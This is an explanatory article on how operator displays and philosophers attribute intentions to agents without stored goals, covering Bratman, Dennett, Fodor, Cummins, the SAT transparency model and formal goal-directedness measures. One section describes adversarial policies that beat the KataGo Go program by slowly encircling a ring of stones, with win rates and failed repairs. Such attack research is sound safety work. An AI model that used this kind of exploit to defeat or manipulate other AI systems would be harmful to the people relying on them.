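# Attributing intentions to agents whose goals are not explicitly represented

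## What operator displays mean by an intention

People usually supervise automated machines through an operator display, a screen or other interface that shows what the machine is doing. Many displays also show an intention, such as the altitude an aircraft will climb to or the route a robot is about to take. In older systems, the machine stores this information and the display copies it. A neural agent, which uses a trained neural network to choose its actions, often has no stored intention to copy, so the display's designers have to work out the intention some other way. Human factors researchers, machine learning researchers and philosophers have all studied how to do this and how far to trust the result.

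An aircraft autopilot is about the simplest case. The two-axis type found in most general aviation aircraft controls pitch and roll, and according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's training chapter *Automated Flight Control*, it can hold a heading and an altitude or fly a programmed course. The pilot dials in an altitude, say 8,000 feet, and the panel shows it. In the system described in Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026), the number appears beside the mode label as the altitude reference. The system switches from capturing the altitude to holding it when the aircraft is 50 feet away. If the pilot changes the number during the capture, the autopilot returns to holding pitch and arms itself to capture the new altitude.

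The number on the panel is the number the controller uses, so the panel can show the wrong target only if there is a hardware fault.

Pilots and air traffic controllers can still make mistakes with the selected altitude. The pilot may have dialled in the wrong one, so some control centres receive the setting by transponder and get an alert when it differs from the altitude they cleared. The pilots' federation IFALPA describes this safeguard in *Downlink of Pilot Selected Levels*. The aircraft may also level off somewhere else first, for instance to meet an intermediate restriction in its flight computer. *The Problem of Low Efficiency of Vertical Intent Flag in DAPs*, a paper that China presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, therefore separates the selected altitude from the "target altitude", the level at which the current manoeuvre will end. Crews can also lose track of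 which automation mode is active, as Singapore's regulator, CAAS, warns in *AC 121-2-6(Rev 0)* (2018). Flying's *Altitude Preselect* describes pilots who approach a glideslope from above with a lower altitude already selected, and then level off unexpectedly. In these cases people may be wrong about whether the target is right or when the autopilot will act on it, but they don't have to guess what the selected number is.

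### What a neural agent has instead

Suppose engineers replace the altitude controller with a neural network and train it by trial and error in a simulator. The network computes a policy, the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. The network's weights, often millions of numbers, determine the policy. A training program adjusts them a little at a time, using a reward to determine the direction of each adjustment. The reward is a score that the engineers define, such as one point for every second the aircraft spends within 50 feet of 8,000 feet.

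In the usual notation the policy is π_θ(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o, where θ stands for the weights. Training looks for weights that make the expected total reward over a flight of T steps large:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The reward r appears in J but not in π, so after training the engineers can delete the scoring program and the network will fly exactly as before. The network does not need to contain the number 8,000 or any representation of the reward, only weights that scored well in the situations that came up in the simulator.

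More than one rule may fit an agent's training flights. If the simulated sky always had a layer of cloud ending just below 8,000 feet, "hold 8,000 feet" and "stay just above the cloud" would earn the same score, and an observer could not tell them apart from the training flights. On a day with higher cloud, the two rules would lead the agent to fly at different altitudes.

An explicitly represented goal is stored in a system in a form that people can read directly, and the system uses it when it acts. The selected altitude meets both conditions. A sticker on the casing that reads "altitude hold" meets only the first, since the controller never uses it. A network might meet only the second if it had an internal pattern that stood for a target and steered its actions, but that nobody could read. Some networks receive a target as an input, which a display could print, but the designer would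 still have to check whether the network has learned to act on it in every situation.

### Belief, desire, goal and intention

Operator displays tend not to distinguish intentions from beliefs, desires and goals. A belief is an agent's information about how things are. A desire is an outcome it favours. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give the example of an air traffic system that people ask to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 and to maximise runway throughput, when it may be impossible to do all of this at once. The system can still have all three as desires, but an agent's goals, in the usual technical sense, have to be compatible with one another. An intention is an outcome the agent is committed to bringing about, as distinct from one it merely favours or causes as a side effect.

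The idea of commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects many earlier philosophers' attempts to reduce intentions to combinations of desire and belief. If such a reduction worked, a display of an agent's strongest desire and its beliefs about how to satisfy it would leave little out. But people settle on plans in advance, sometimes by picking one of two options they find equally attractive, and the plan guides what they do later. The two desires may still be equal after the choice, even though the person now has a plan. A person can also have a stronger desire to do something than not to do it and still be undecided, as the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes.

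Bratman distinguishes intentions from desires by requiring intentions to be consistent. Someone who knows there is time for only one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions have to fit together into a plan that the person could carry out if their beliefs are true, because the purpose of intentions is to coordinate action over time. Bratman admits that this is only an indirect argument against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs. He shows what a theory without the reduction would look like and leaves readers to judge whether it is more plausible.

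One of Bratman's examples raises a problem for inferring intentions from behaviour. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but there is a reward for hitting either, so it makes sense to try for both. The player hits target 1 through skill and, it seems, intentionally. If the player intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit target 2, and it would be irrational to hold both intentions while knowing that both can't succeed. Since the player is not being irrational, Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do that very thing. A display that listed "hit target 1" and "hit target 2" as the player's intentions would correctly show what the player was aiming at, but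 would wrongly present both as commitments.

Commitment is a large part of what makes an intention useful to an operator for predicting what a robot will do. A robot that merely favours the northern route may take the southern one when conditions shift slightly, while a robot committed to the northern route should keep trying it for a while.

### Software with intentions to show

Rao and Georgeff turned Bratman's theory into a software design called belief-desire-intention (BDI). In air traffic, the wind can change while a program is still calculating, so recalculating everything at each step takes too long, and carrying out an old plan regardless risks failure. They therefore gave the system a component, called its intentions, that records the course of action it has currently chosen.

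In the abstract design, beliefs, desires and intentions are three data structures that other programs can update and query. On each pass through a loop, the software reads new events, generates options, adds the ones it selects to the intention structure and executes an action if one is due. It then drops intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible. A trial version called OASIS ran at Sydney airport on live radar data, with one agent for each arriving aircraft and up to 70 or 80 agents at a time. Its sequencing agent kept to a landing order until all the aircraft had landed or until it calculated that the next one could no longer make its assigned time, so a change in the wind alone did not reopen the schedule.

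Rao and Georgeff also describe other degrees of commitment. These range from agents that refuse any change of belief or desire that conflicts with their commitments to agents that will drop a commitment when either changes. If a display read "land at 19:00", an operator would predict different behavior depending on the type of agent, and so would need to know when the agent gives up an intention as well as what it intends.

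They say none of this storage is strictly necessary, since engineers can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions and then build it without a separate data structure for each. They kept the structures partly to help the system communicate with people, and storing the intention made it easy to display.

### The SAT model

Display designers took up this vocabulary. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model for the US Army Research Laboratory. It describes what an interface should show about an autonomous agent. They name Rao and Georgeff's framework and Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness as two of its foundations. In Endsley's theory, a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next.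 SAT has a level of information to support each of these steps.

| Level | What the display shows | An example from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | A route on a map, dashed while it is a proposal and solid once the operator confirms it |
| 2 | The reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them | Larger icons for vehicles that can reach the target sooner |
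| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | Wide margins around a path that the vehicle may not follow exactly |

An operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. The display is meant to help operators accept the agent's suggestions when it is right and override them when it is wrong, not to increase their trust in it. Chen and colleagues expect a good display to lower trust in an unreliable agent.

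These displays were designed for agents that stored things a display could show. One was a robot for infantry squads, whose goal-reasoning software produced an explicit list of states to reach and actions for reaching them. When the robot selected a different goal, an icon on its display changed (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020, *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*). Another was a planner for teams of unmanned vehicles, which used a library of ready-made manoeuvres called plays.

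Perelman and colleagues define an intention as the "sequence of Actions required for a vehicle to achieve its Goals," but later in the same document they describe intentions as what the agent has chosen to do. The difference hardly matters for a planner that stores its chosen sequence, but it matters a good deal for a neural agent, because an outsider with a map can calculate which actions a goal requires without learning anything about what the agent has chosen.

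Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model on the job of directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with level 1 information alone, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. The agent was wrong in three missions per block because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose as the display showed more information, but workload and response time did not.

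A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), adds that the participants were college students and that they were best at telling good recommendations from bad ones when all three levels were displayed. In a follow-up that tested uncertainty separately, performance was again best with the most information, though this time people took longer to respond. More information did not always help. In a study of a convoy-planning agent, participants who knew little about the alternative route became less complacent when the agent gave a reason for changing route, such as dense fog ahead. But when it also gave the age of the report, they did about as badly as people given no reason.

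In the vehicle experiment, a simulated agent that the experimenters could quickly reconfigure recommended plans for vehicles and routes. When the agent was wrong, its plan was bad, but the display still reported that plan correctly. The results are therefore decent evidence that people make better decisions when they can see a plan and the reasons for it, but they don't cover intentions that a designer had to infer and may have inferred wrongly. The 2018 review discusses the spread of machine learning and extends the model to two-way communication between people and agents, but its account of how an agent decides still includes a current goal, an intent and a plan.

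### Where a displayed intention can come from

The same review illustrates the model with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. When the vehicle selects a plan to go to the tree, its predictions include reaching the tree but not the sign. If a neural network with no stored plan is driving instead, and the vehicle is heading for the tree, should the screen read "going to the tree"?

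When a display says that a vehicle intends to reach the tree, the meaning depends on the designer. It might mean only that vehicles under this policy have usually ended up at the tree from the current position. It might mean that something inside the network represents the tree and steers the vehicle towards it. In Bratman's sense of intention, it would also mean that if a fallen branch blocked the path, the vehicle would look for a way round instead of simply turning to the sign. A separate question is whether the display predicts correctly in situations unlike those in which the agent was trained or observed, such as when someone has moved the tree, or when the sign no longer stands behind it as it always had. Operators need the display most in these situations, but it has been tested least in them.

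When an agent has no stored goal, a designer can look for its intention in four places. The simplest method is behavioural attribution, which ascribes an intention only from what people have observed the agent do. It can be applied to any agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, provides a general defence of this method. But if the tree and the sign have always stood in line, the agent's past journeys are consistent with either destination.

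An internal readout is a plan or goal decoded from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns an observation into an action. Typically, researchers train a second, smaller program to predict from those numbers where the vehicle will go. A successful prediction shows that the activations contain this information. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the vehicle changes course.

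A display can also use evidence collected earlier, while the agent is being trained. An outcome record stores the results the agent learns to expect from its actions, so that the display can show them later. However, an agent can expect a result without intending it. For example, a vehicle that crosses a wet field on its way to the tree may have learned to expect muddy wheels without intending to get them muddy.

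Agents that produce language can give a self-report, a statement of what they are trying to do. An operator can read it without special tools and ask follow-up questions. But the self-report is also an output of the network, and training that made the network drive reliably did not necessarily make it describe its driving accurately.

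## A chess program said to want its queen out early

In the 1970s the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett recounts the conversation in *A Cure for the Common Code*, and Cummins (1986) quotes the passage in *Inexplicit Information*. The remark was useful to anyone about to play the rival, because an opponent can attack an early queen with less valuable pieces and often gains a move each time it retreats. The designer said one could usually count on chasing this queen around the board.

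Dennett adds that the program had many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in any of them meant "I should get my queen out early". A display that read "intends to bring its queen out early" would have predicted the program's play, but nobody could have copied that line from the program the way an autopilot's panel copies the selected altitude. Philosophers disagree about whether such a line would be true and what would make it true.

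### Three ways to predict a machine

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three "stances" that an opponent could take towards a chess computer. In the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle someone could trace the electrical energy through the computer until it printed a move, though nobody would try. People mostly take this stance when something has gone wrong. For example, they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

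In the design stance, the opponent assumes that each part of the machine does its job, then traces the program's instructions to predict the machine's move. The prediction holds unless the machine malfunctions. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. But Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

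That leaves the intentional stance, which Dennett (1981) sets out in steps in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. Finally, the predictor expects it to do whatever would best further those wants if those beliefs were true.

Suppose a computer could take your knight, but you would win its rook a few moves later. It has the position and the rules, and it searches far enough ahead to find the line that loses the rook, so you credit it with believing that the capture would lose the rook. It plays to win, so you credit it with wanting to keep its rook. You predict that it won't take the knight, and you can do this in a few seconds without having seen its code. Often the method only narrows the possibilities. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal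 moves in a typical position have any merit. Researchers have since made the method numerical, using probabilities for the beliefs and utilities for the desires.

The queen remark doesn't follow from these steps. A rational player usually wouldn't bring its queen out early, so someone who only worked out good moves would have predicted the opposite of what the program did. Dennett allows for this by having predictors start from perfect rationality and revise downwards, and he says they need a special story about the origin of any false belief they attribute. In the queen's case, the revision presumably came from watching the program play, so the designer's remark attributes a belief to the program on the evidence of its past games.

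Dennett also lists ways a prediction can fail even when the machine is working properly. The predictor may be worse at chess than the machine, or may not know what information or goals it has. The position may have no single best move. The program may also have a design weakness, which the predictor can't foresee because taking this stance means assuming that the design is good.

The intentional stance can look too easy, since a person could apply it to anything. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett excludes it because everyone already knew that and chose the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit. With a chess computer, people can use the stance to make predictions that they have no other practical way to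 make.

### Patterns without an inner sentence

A description might be useful for prediction but still false. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses an account of what makes any pattern real to argue that the description can be true.

Dennett starts with pictures made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. A computer adds noise by changing some of the dots. Sending someone such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett says that a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

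Information theory shows how much the rule saves. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the best possible code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Encoding the exceptions takes about 73 bits when one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 when a quarter are wrong. Even at a quarter, describing the picture as bars with exceptions saves some bits, counting the short rule for the bars. When half the dots are wrong, H(p) equals 1 and the saving disappears because the picture is random. By this standard, the queen remark describes a real pattern if it shortens the description of the program's games, even though the program sometimes doesn't bring its queen out early.

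Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and any other cell turns or stays off. Using only this rule, someone could in principle build a general-purpose computer on the grid and have it play chess against itself. One published estimate for a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer is about 10¹³ cells. An observer could predict the next chess move perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells for a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who saw that the grid was playing chess could instead look for a good move, and would usually save an enormous amount of work but make some errors.

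The example gives decent support to the claim that a description in terms of chess can be true of a world whose only law concerns neighbouring cells. It gives less support to the claim about the queen, because the machine in the grid copies an ordinary chess program and so contains symbols for pieces and moves. Dennett uses a second set of dot pictures to argue that a pattern in behaviour can exist without a matching internal structure. The computer scatters black dots so that they cluster around five centres. It then repeatedly picks a small window at random and gives every dot in it the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although no step in the process specifies a bar. Dennett thinks that evolution and learning can produce rational behaviour in a similar way, much as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

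Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that there may be no deeper fact about which of two successful accounts gives a person's real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a compact account of Ella's beliefs and desires that predicts well over the years. The accounts mostly agree, but Brown's implies that Ella will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order at dinner. This is a serious limitation for an operator, because two displays could have equally good records and still show different intentions in the one case where the operator most needs to know. On Dennett's view, a good overall record would not settle which display to trust.

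### Fodor's demand for an inner cause

The philosopher Jerry Fodor required much more of a desire than a pattern in behaviour. *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (Dennett, 1988) summarises his position, which Fodor called Intentional Realism, as the view that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes passages in which Fodor says that someone who has a belief or desire stands in a certain relation to a mental representation, and that each such relation corresponds to a belief or desire. On this view, wanting the queen out would mean having an inner symbol for the queen being out in the part of the system that handles desires, and that symbol would help cause the moves.

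Fodor knew about the queen example. Chandler reports that he accepted that people attribute beliefs and desires where no inner representation exists, but thought such cases were derivative and explained nothing. He compared them with impure water. People used to call many liquids water, and H₂O turned out to be what quenched thirst in all of them. Similarly, he thought that whenever an explanation by belief and desire succeeds, it succeeds because of inner causes.

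This goes back to an argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson. A person may have a good reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason. The natural way to identify the real reason is as the one that caused the action. If so, an attribution that mentions no cause might fit the behaviour without explaining it.

Dennett replies that we do find causes when we take the intentional stance. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and to predict the difference we need to know what passers-by will believe after reading it. Changing the colour of the lettering matters much less than changing the meaning. This is good evidence that beliefs affect behaviour, though it doesn't show whether each belief is a separate item in the head, as Fodor claimed.

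Dennett is less opposed to Fodor on that question than one might expect. In *True Believers* he separates two empirical claims. The first is that people's behaviour shows the pattern the stance describes, which he considers proved beyond reasonable doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour. He thinks some loose version of the second claim is probably right, because brains have to cope with an explosive number of possible situations and language is the only known system flexible enough to represent them all. But he insists on empirical evidence for it. Neural agents require the same kind of investigation. Researchers have found evidence that some game-playing networks represent future moves internally, which they could not have established just by observing that the networks play well.

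### Where the information might be

Even if no symbol in the program means "get the queen out early", something about the program makes it do this. Cummins asks what that could be, and calls information that a system has without any symbol for it "inexplicit". He sets aside as boring the case where the program contains a rule such as "in circumstance C, make it a goal to deploy the highest-rated piece". If C regularly comes up early, the running program will regularly store the goal of deploying its queen, even though the code doesn't refer to queens. A display could print that goal, but someone who read only the code would miss it.

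In one case, the information lies in the order in which the program does things. Cummins imagines a machine that diagnoses faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply is fine, although it has stored no record of this. A chess program could work similarly. Suppose that, to hold the queen back, its programmer has it consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no piece of lower value has an acceptable move. Suppose also that its scoring favours aggressive moves, which suits the later stages of a game. Early in the game, few moves by these pieces are aggressive enough to be acceptable, so the program keeps turning to the queen too soon.

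The information can also lie partly in the surroundings. A visitor can find Cummins's house by following directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon", which don't include its location and fail if the car has moved. Similarly, a chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. The queen then comes out early in game after game. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

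Finally, the program might run an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins denies that the program would believe this instruction, although it seems to represent the goal explicitly. The program would carry it out, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. A belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's record of the current position might meet both conditions, but its instructions wouldn't, because they are not represented to the program at all.

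All of these programs could play the same games for a while, and the designer's complaint would be fair in each case, but they would behave differently in a new situation. Against a beginner who doesn't attack the knights, the program with poor central tactics might keep its queen back, while the one with the direct instruction would still bring it out. Changing how aggressive moves are scored would stop the program that considers low-value pieces first from bringing its queen out early, but it would not affect the one with the instruction. Someone who knew only that "it thinks it should get its queen out early" could not predict these differences.

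Chandler suggests that the program is better described as having a tacit desire to get its queen out, because producing that result is the function of its behaviour. This would suit a program designed to bring its queen out. It fits badly with Cummins's program that considers less valuable pieces first, where the early queen is a side effect of a design with the opposite purpose.

### Objections to the stance

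If successful prediction were all that mattered, a machine with no intelligence might qualify as a thinker. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a hypothetical one. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine can hold an hour's conversation on any subject, but it has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of all its replies.

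Block also imagines Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears brilliant because he copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. An observer who credited Jones with deep plans would predict his moves well, but the plans would belong to the grandmasters.

One objection is that nobody could build the talking machine, since Block himself puts the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. This seems right, but it doesn't affect Dennett's reasons for expecting inner representations in real systems, which are about what can be built. Small lookup tables do exist in chess, where many programs play their first moves from a stored "opening book". If the early queen moves came from the book, the designer's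 remark would predict them perfectly but might fail as soon as the opponent played something the book didn't cover.

People's mistakes pose a different problem. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) points out that an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, so the stance in its pure form cannot describe ordinary errors. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Dennett's early account has the customer look first for an odd belief or motive, such as thinking a quarter is worth 23 cents or trying to cheat. Stich says that most of us would assume the boy isn't yet good at sums. Similarly, an astronaut may set the controls wrongly because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window. These are good explanations, and they depend on the person being less than rational.

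Stich also does not think that evolution guarantees rationality. An animal that falls ill after one meal may be better off avoiding all similar food, even though most of its resulting beliefs about which foods are poisonous are false.

Dennett's practice of revising downwards from perfect rationality is a partial answer. It lets the customer say that the boy wants to give the right change but is bad at arithmetic. However, we can't work out which mistakes to expect from the assumption of rationality alone. The customer knows from experience that children make mistakes with sums, and the chess designer knew about the queen from watching games. When nobody has such experience, predictions can rest only on the assumption of perfect rationality.

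Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects that Dennett attributes beliefs and wants too freely. Dennett would say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. Bennett would allow talk of beliefs and wants only where it unifies behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so there is no need to say that it wants food. Another animal gets food by many different movements in response to many different sights and smells. In each episode the animal could get food and did something likely to get it, or at least the situation resembled one of that kind. A list of stimuli could not capture what these episodes have in common.

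Dennett would still grant the thermostat beliefs in some minimal sense. He sees no sharp point at which a regulator becomes a believer, only a long series of machines with more and more ways of sensing the world and acting on it. Bennett agrees that it is a matter of degree, but adds that some things don't qualify at all. They disagree less than they seem to, and Bennett's condition gives designers something to test. If the chess program always brings its queen out by the same move on the same turn, describing that habit is enough to explain what it does. If it gets the queen out by different routes, and finds another when an opponent blocks the usual one, there is a much better case for saying that it wants the queen out.

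Critics have also charged that on Dennett's account beliefs and desires are merely useful fictions. He invited this charge by calling them, in an early passage that Stich quotes, "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. He later preferred to compare them with centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of an object but are far from arbitrary. His main reply, in *Real Patterns*, is that anyone is free to take up the stance or not, but whether its predictions succeed is a matter of fact. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but no one has ever got rich by betting on them, whereas people who bet on what others want and believe do far better than chance.

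That answers the charge for predictions, but not entirely for an operator who takes "intends" to describe the machine itself, since Dennett admits that two conflicting attributions may both succeed.

### What the line on the display would claim

Suppose a display beside the board reads "intends to attack the queen". The table shows how each view applies to that line. Block's argument is about intelligence, and the table extends it to intention.

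| View | What the line claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Treating the program as a player that is after the queen predicts its moves well | It keeps passing up good chances to attack the queen |
| Fodor | An inner state that represents attacking the queen is helping to cause the moves | Inspection finds no such state, even though the predictions come true |
| Cummins | The program has stored this as a goal; otherwise the line should say that its rules or its opponent's play tend to produce the attack | The attack follows from the order of search, with no goal stored |
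| Block | The program produces the attack by its own processing | The moves come from a list that its programmers wrote |
| Stich | The program has this aim and may pursue it badly | Its errors make no sense as failed attacks on the queen |
| Bennett | Its varied moves have in common that they threaten the queen | One simple trigger accounts for all of them |

The program's play alone could support the claim that it wants its queen out early, as Dennett or Bennett would read that claim. Supporting it on Fodor's reading requires looking inside the program, as does deciding between Cummins's possibilities with any confidence.

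None of the readings guarantees commitment in Bratman's sense. A chess program that searches afresh on every turn may attack the queen now and drop the attack a move later because another line scores slightly higher. Displaying "Currently favours attacking the queen" would be more accurate, but the operator could infer less from it about the next five moves.

### Go programs that lose to an encirclement

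Chess programs of the 1970s made many mistakes, so it was not very surprising when one failed to play rationally. Modern Go programs are a stronger test of the assumption that a program plays rationally, because they play far better than people. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look further ahead.

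A human observer usually can't predict KataGo's next move because the observer is the weaker player, which is the reason Dennett gave. But the observer can make the coarser prediction that KataGo will find some way to win. Assuming that it wants to win was a very reliable way to predict this.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained another network solely to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly encircles the ring from outside. A competent human would notice the danger and rescue the ring, but KataGo tends to play elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs. The Financial Times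 reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, had used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

It was still fair to say that KataGo wanted to win. Its training had rewarded winning, its search still favoured moves that it rated as likely to win, and it went on beating ordinary opponents. But someone who used that attribution to predict its next move would have expected it to save its stones. This is the kind of design weakness that Dennett said the intentional stance could not foresee. After seeing the attack, people could say that KataGo wants to win but misjudges the safety of ring-shaped groups, a flaw that nothing in its thousands of brilliant games would have suggested.

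Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and a new attacker won 81%. They also replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and a new attacker won 78%. The repairs protected against some older attacks, but most of the reliable new attacks still worked by encircling a ring.

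## A mouse looking for cheese and a car that hits a pedestrian

Dennett judged an attribution by how well it predicts, but he gave no way to measure this. Without a measure, it is hard to say how much better "it is heading for the cheese" predicts a mouse's movements than "it tends to turn left". Computer scientists have since proposed several measures.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that has produced a series of movements. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it.

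Some things are clearly easier to describe as devices, and others as agents. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The network that suggested moves for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is much easier to describe as an agent, even though on its own it only reacts to the current position and doesn't look ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

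To compare the descriptions numerically, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule. Let M_d be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, gave to the observed movements, and let M_g be the same for the agent descriptions. An observer who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely should then conclude that

P(agent | movements) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the square ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon, and could make mistakes. The table gives each description's penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the movements, so a lower penalty means a better prediction.

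| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference in penalties gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been unlikely to get there.

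The random case shows a weakness of the method. Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but neither kind of description predicts its moves well. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have had a penalty of 138.6, which is lower than either kind's. The 92% only means that the device descriptions did less badly than the agent descriptions.

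The result also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The penalty was 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent that kept one goal throughout, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent penalty fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked very much like an agent. The researchers accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

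### The mouse's score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the behaviour by assuming the system has that goal than by guessing at random.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves one way or the other. Suppose we think the mouse wants the cheese, and we give it a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse could want the cheese and still make mistakes, so we need predictions for mice of every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as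 random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. With a single choice between two directions, these policies go to the cheese with probability

q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows q approaches 1.

Now suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese with probability p. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best of these policies gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

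MEG = max over q of [p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)] − log₂ ½.

The derivative of the bracket with respect to q is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p. So the best model mouse is exactly as reliable as the real one. Since −log₂ ½ is 1,

MEG = 1 − H(p),

where H is the function that measured the cost of noise in Dennett's dot pictures. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has H(1) = 0 and scores 1 bit. One that goes to it 75% of the time has H(0.75) ≈ 0.81 and scores about 0.19 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

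MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report 0.69 (1 bit) for the perfect mouse and 0.19 (about 0.28 bits) for a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

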